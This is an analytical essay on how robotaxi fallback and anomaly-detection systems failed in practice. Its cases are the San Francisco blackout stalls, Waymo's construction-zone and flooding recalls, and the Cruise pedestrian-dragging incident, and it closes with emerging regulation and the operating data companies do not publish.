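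The stationary cars obstructed emergency services as well as traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because ending new trips does not clear the cars already on the street.

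Hotline callers and the cars needed Waymo's help at the same time. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's figures as 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo has not published how long an answer takes, but assuming two minutes per request and all 70 operators on duty, they could answer 35 requests a minute, enough for one request from each car every 86 minutes. One request from each of the 829 cars in the blackout area would keep all 70 operators busy for 24 minutes, with nobody left for the other cities.

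None of these accounts mentions conformal prediction or a drift detector. The blackout is evidence about what happens when a cautious system makes many similar requests at once, whatever method triggers them.

### Whose failure was it?

In the days after the blackout, several outside experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the operators. In a later filing, Waymo attributed the long waits to the volume of requests and did not mention a lost connection.

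The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued that it was common enough to plan for, because California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she also called for regulation of remote operations.

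In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised a possibility closer to Waymo's eventual explanation. He suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when they outnumber operators, which can make delays much longer than the shortage alone would. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An operator may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the software treats each request separately.

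Smith's other objection concerns the fallback itself. Under the SAE standard, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 car relies on a person. He says a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. He has been pressing for a minimum standard for minimal risk conditions, so that stopping anywhere would not qualify.

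Koopman's diagnosis is persuasive on staffing and the late suspension, but the waiting rule was a design choice, and it had no effective deadline. As with AESOP, the drone planner that queries a language model, the remedy is a default action for when no answer comes. A robotaxi could pull over before the intersection, or treat it as a four-way stop if its own confidence is high enough. Several companies, including Waymo, told a US senator that their cars typically pull over if they cannot communicate with an operator in time, but this did not keep the intersections clear on the night of the blackout.

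### Fewer questions and faster warnings

Waymo has since given its software a way to mark a region as blacked out. The software can then attribute dark signals there to the outage, so cars need to send operators fewer requests. This is more effective than adding operators. Suppose the 500 waiting vehicles in the example are at 50 intersections, and one answer can serve every vehicle at an intersection. Twenty operators could then answer them all in six minutes.

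Asking operators less often could also mean missing more dangers, depending on how often their answers differed from what the car would have done anyway. If operators almost always confirmed the car's plan, dropping the question adds little risk. Waymo has not published how often their answers differed.

Operators make mistakes too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that received wrong information from a remote operator and then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject an operator's suggestion.

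The company has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It does not describe the method or threshold. A simple calculation shows how fast such an alert could be. Suppose a fleet normally makes two of these requests a minute and a blackout raises this to ten. If the requests arrive independently, CUSUM adds

x ln(10/2) − (10 − 2)

each minute, where x is the number of requests in that minute. With ten requests, the sum grows by about 8.1, so it passes a threshold of 14 after two minutes. The same threshold guarantees an average of at least 1.2 million minutes, or 2.3 years, between false alarms. The normal rate would have to vary with the time of day and the number of cars on the road, or every rush hour might look like a blackout. Even so, counting requests across a fleet is far easier than judging a single camera image, and a two-minute warning is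 a large improvement on the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo listed further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company did not say when it would have more capacity. KQED reported that Waymo also would not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software.

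### Cars that did not stop

The opposite error appeared a few months later. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing with the federal road-safety regulator, lists 13 such entries:

| Date | Place | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
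| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between the cones of a closed lane |

The filing mentions no collision in any of them. According to the filing, the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. An anomaly score might help with failed recognition, but it would not help if the car recognised the cones and steered between them anyway, because the mistake would then be in the car's decision.

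Misses can also come in clusters, since every car runs the same software. If cars independently missed 1% of closures, the fleet would have to pass about 700 closures in a day for seven entries to be typical. A flaw that affects every car in the same kind of scene is a more likely explanation. Operators who estimate risk from a test miss rate should therefore expect long periods without failures, followed by several failures close together.

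A decision about the whole fleet limited the damage. Waymo's safety committee began to review the Phoenix entries on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the response to planned closures. That did not prevent the May entries, and the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time only a day after the seven cars had entered the closed lanes. Waymo began to install new software on 16 June and to return to freeways on 25 June.

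The new software recognises construction zones better and slows the car when it may be inside one, a graded response that suits uncertain evidence. Waymo also let remote operators help more in these zones. That is sensible for a single car, but it adds to the operators' workload, and a large unplanned closure could produce another queue.

### When the alarm was right and the response wrong

An earlier Waymo recall concerned cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such a car could lose control in the water even if its detector had a miss rate of zero.

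The most serious known case of a harmful fallback involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. In its November 2023 recall notice, Cruise attributed the movement to its collision-detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

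Pulling over is normally the better response to a minor collision because it clears the lane. It was dangerous here because the car had misjudged the situation. In Sinha and colleagues' terms, the roadside belongs to the recovery set only if the car can reach it safely, and no route is safe with a person under the car. Checking the planned path ahead would not have revealed her. The system would have needed information about the space beneath the car, or a rule to stay still after any impact with a person until someone had looked underneath.

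No fixed rule would have worked in the worst incidents in both cities, or even in both San Francisco incidents. A car there injured a pedestrian by moving in 2023, and stationary cars blocked an ambulance in 2025. After contact with a person, moving can do far more harm than blocking a lane, so staying still is the safer default. A long stop is harder to justify at a dark traffic light when there is no sign of a collision.

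### What the rules require

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved a draft international regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations notified member countries of the draft, Regulation No. 185, on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which the regulation applies.

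The regulation requires a manufacturer to present a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and to keep monitoring its vehicles in service. The central standard, which Connected Automated Driving quotes from a companion draft, is that the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Officials who presented the drafts said that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

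A manufacturer can therefore use a conformal bound as evidence, but it must justify the bound it chooses. The session reports mention no maximum false alarm rate or miss rate, which is defensible because a single limit would suit neither a car that slows down after an alarm nor one that stops. Without a set limit, the quality of the manufacturer's argument and of the data behind it matters much more.

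The UN drafts replace the term "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition" and require manufacturers to report when a system needs to reach one but fails. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the April draft, points out two gaps in this duty. The duty does not cover a car that reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, or one that gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way. The blackout could fall into the first gap and a less serious version of the Cruise case into the second, though other reporting duties may apply, especially after an injury.

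In the United States, the recall system addresses defects after they are discovered. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, including standards for operators' qualifications or response times. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that he had asked federal safety officials to investigate.

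Some states have gone further on blocked roads. A California law required operators, by 1 July 2026, to run a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call during the blackout lasted about a hundred times as long. The law also lets emergency services order autonomous vehicles to avoid an area. Texas introduced rules in 2026 after robotaxis blocked first responders there. They cover licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

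These state rules apply once a vehicle is in the way. As described, they let companies decide how often their cars may stop needlessly and how many dangers their monitors may miss. A response-time limit still puts indirect pressure on companies to reduce false alarms, since a company whose cars block fewer emergency vehicles will receive fewer calls.

### What operators do not publish

Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often remote operators help their cars. All seven refused to answer, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether a typical robotaxi gets help once an hour or once a month.

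Even the number of stops in the blackout became public only under pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company would not give it at a hearing on 9 January. A judge then required companies to support their confidentiality claims with detailed facts, according to CPUC (2026), the state's utilities commission. Waymo disclosed the total on 30 January but maintained that similar data in its quarterly reports should stay confidential. The city still does not have the length and location of each stop, which SFMTA wants so it can check whether cars tend to stop near fire stations or on evacuation routes.

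The public record covers only parts of what an estimate of field performance would need:

| Quantity | Data needed | What Waymo has made public |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | All requests for help, and how many were unnecessary | Long stops during one blackout, without their causes |
| Miss rate | Dangerous situations met, with and without an alarm | 13 entries into closed zones, but not how many zones its cars avoided |
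| Delay | Time from each request to its answer | Average connection delays of 150 milliseconds to US operators and 250 to those abroad |
| Safety of the fallback | Place, length and consequences of each stop | The share of blackout stops that needed retrieval |

The most important missing figures are the denominators, such as the number of freeway closures Waymo's cars encountered. Thirteen entries would be a miss rate of 1.3% if the cars had encountered 1,000 closures, but 0.013% if they had encountered 100,000. Both rates are compatible with the recall filing, but they would justify very different judgments of the software.

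The published connection delays are also easy to misread because they leave out the wait for an operator to become free. A message takes a quarter of a second to travel between a car and an operator abroad, but a car in the blackout could wait minutes for an operator, so faster connections would have made almost no difference that night.

Crash statistics cannot fill these gaps. Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco, which is evidence that the whole system works well in normal conditions. But the same crash rate could come from a monitor that rarely misses a problem or from a poor monitor on a car that rarely needs one. The figure also excludes failures that don't cause a crash, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

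Companies have some reason to be cautious about raw counts, which can make a firm whose cars request help early look worse than one whose cars keep driving. Waymo also points out that only expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed help. But a random sample is enough to estimate the share of unnecessary requests. If independent experts examined 300 randomly chosen requests and judged 60% of them unnecessary, the true share would lie within about 6 percentage points of that, at 95% confidence.

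Misses are much harder to audit. At the rates assumed at the start, about one trip in 125,000 includes a missed danger, so reviewers who picked trips at random would have to watch that many recordings, on average, to find one. They could find misses faster by concentrating on hard braking, complaints and places where other cars had trouble, but that sample would not directly give the overall rate. With access to the requests, a regulator could therefore check a fleet's false alarm rate within weeks, but its estimate of the miss rate would still depend heavily on staged tests.
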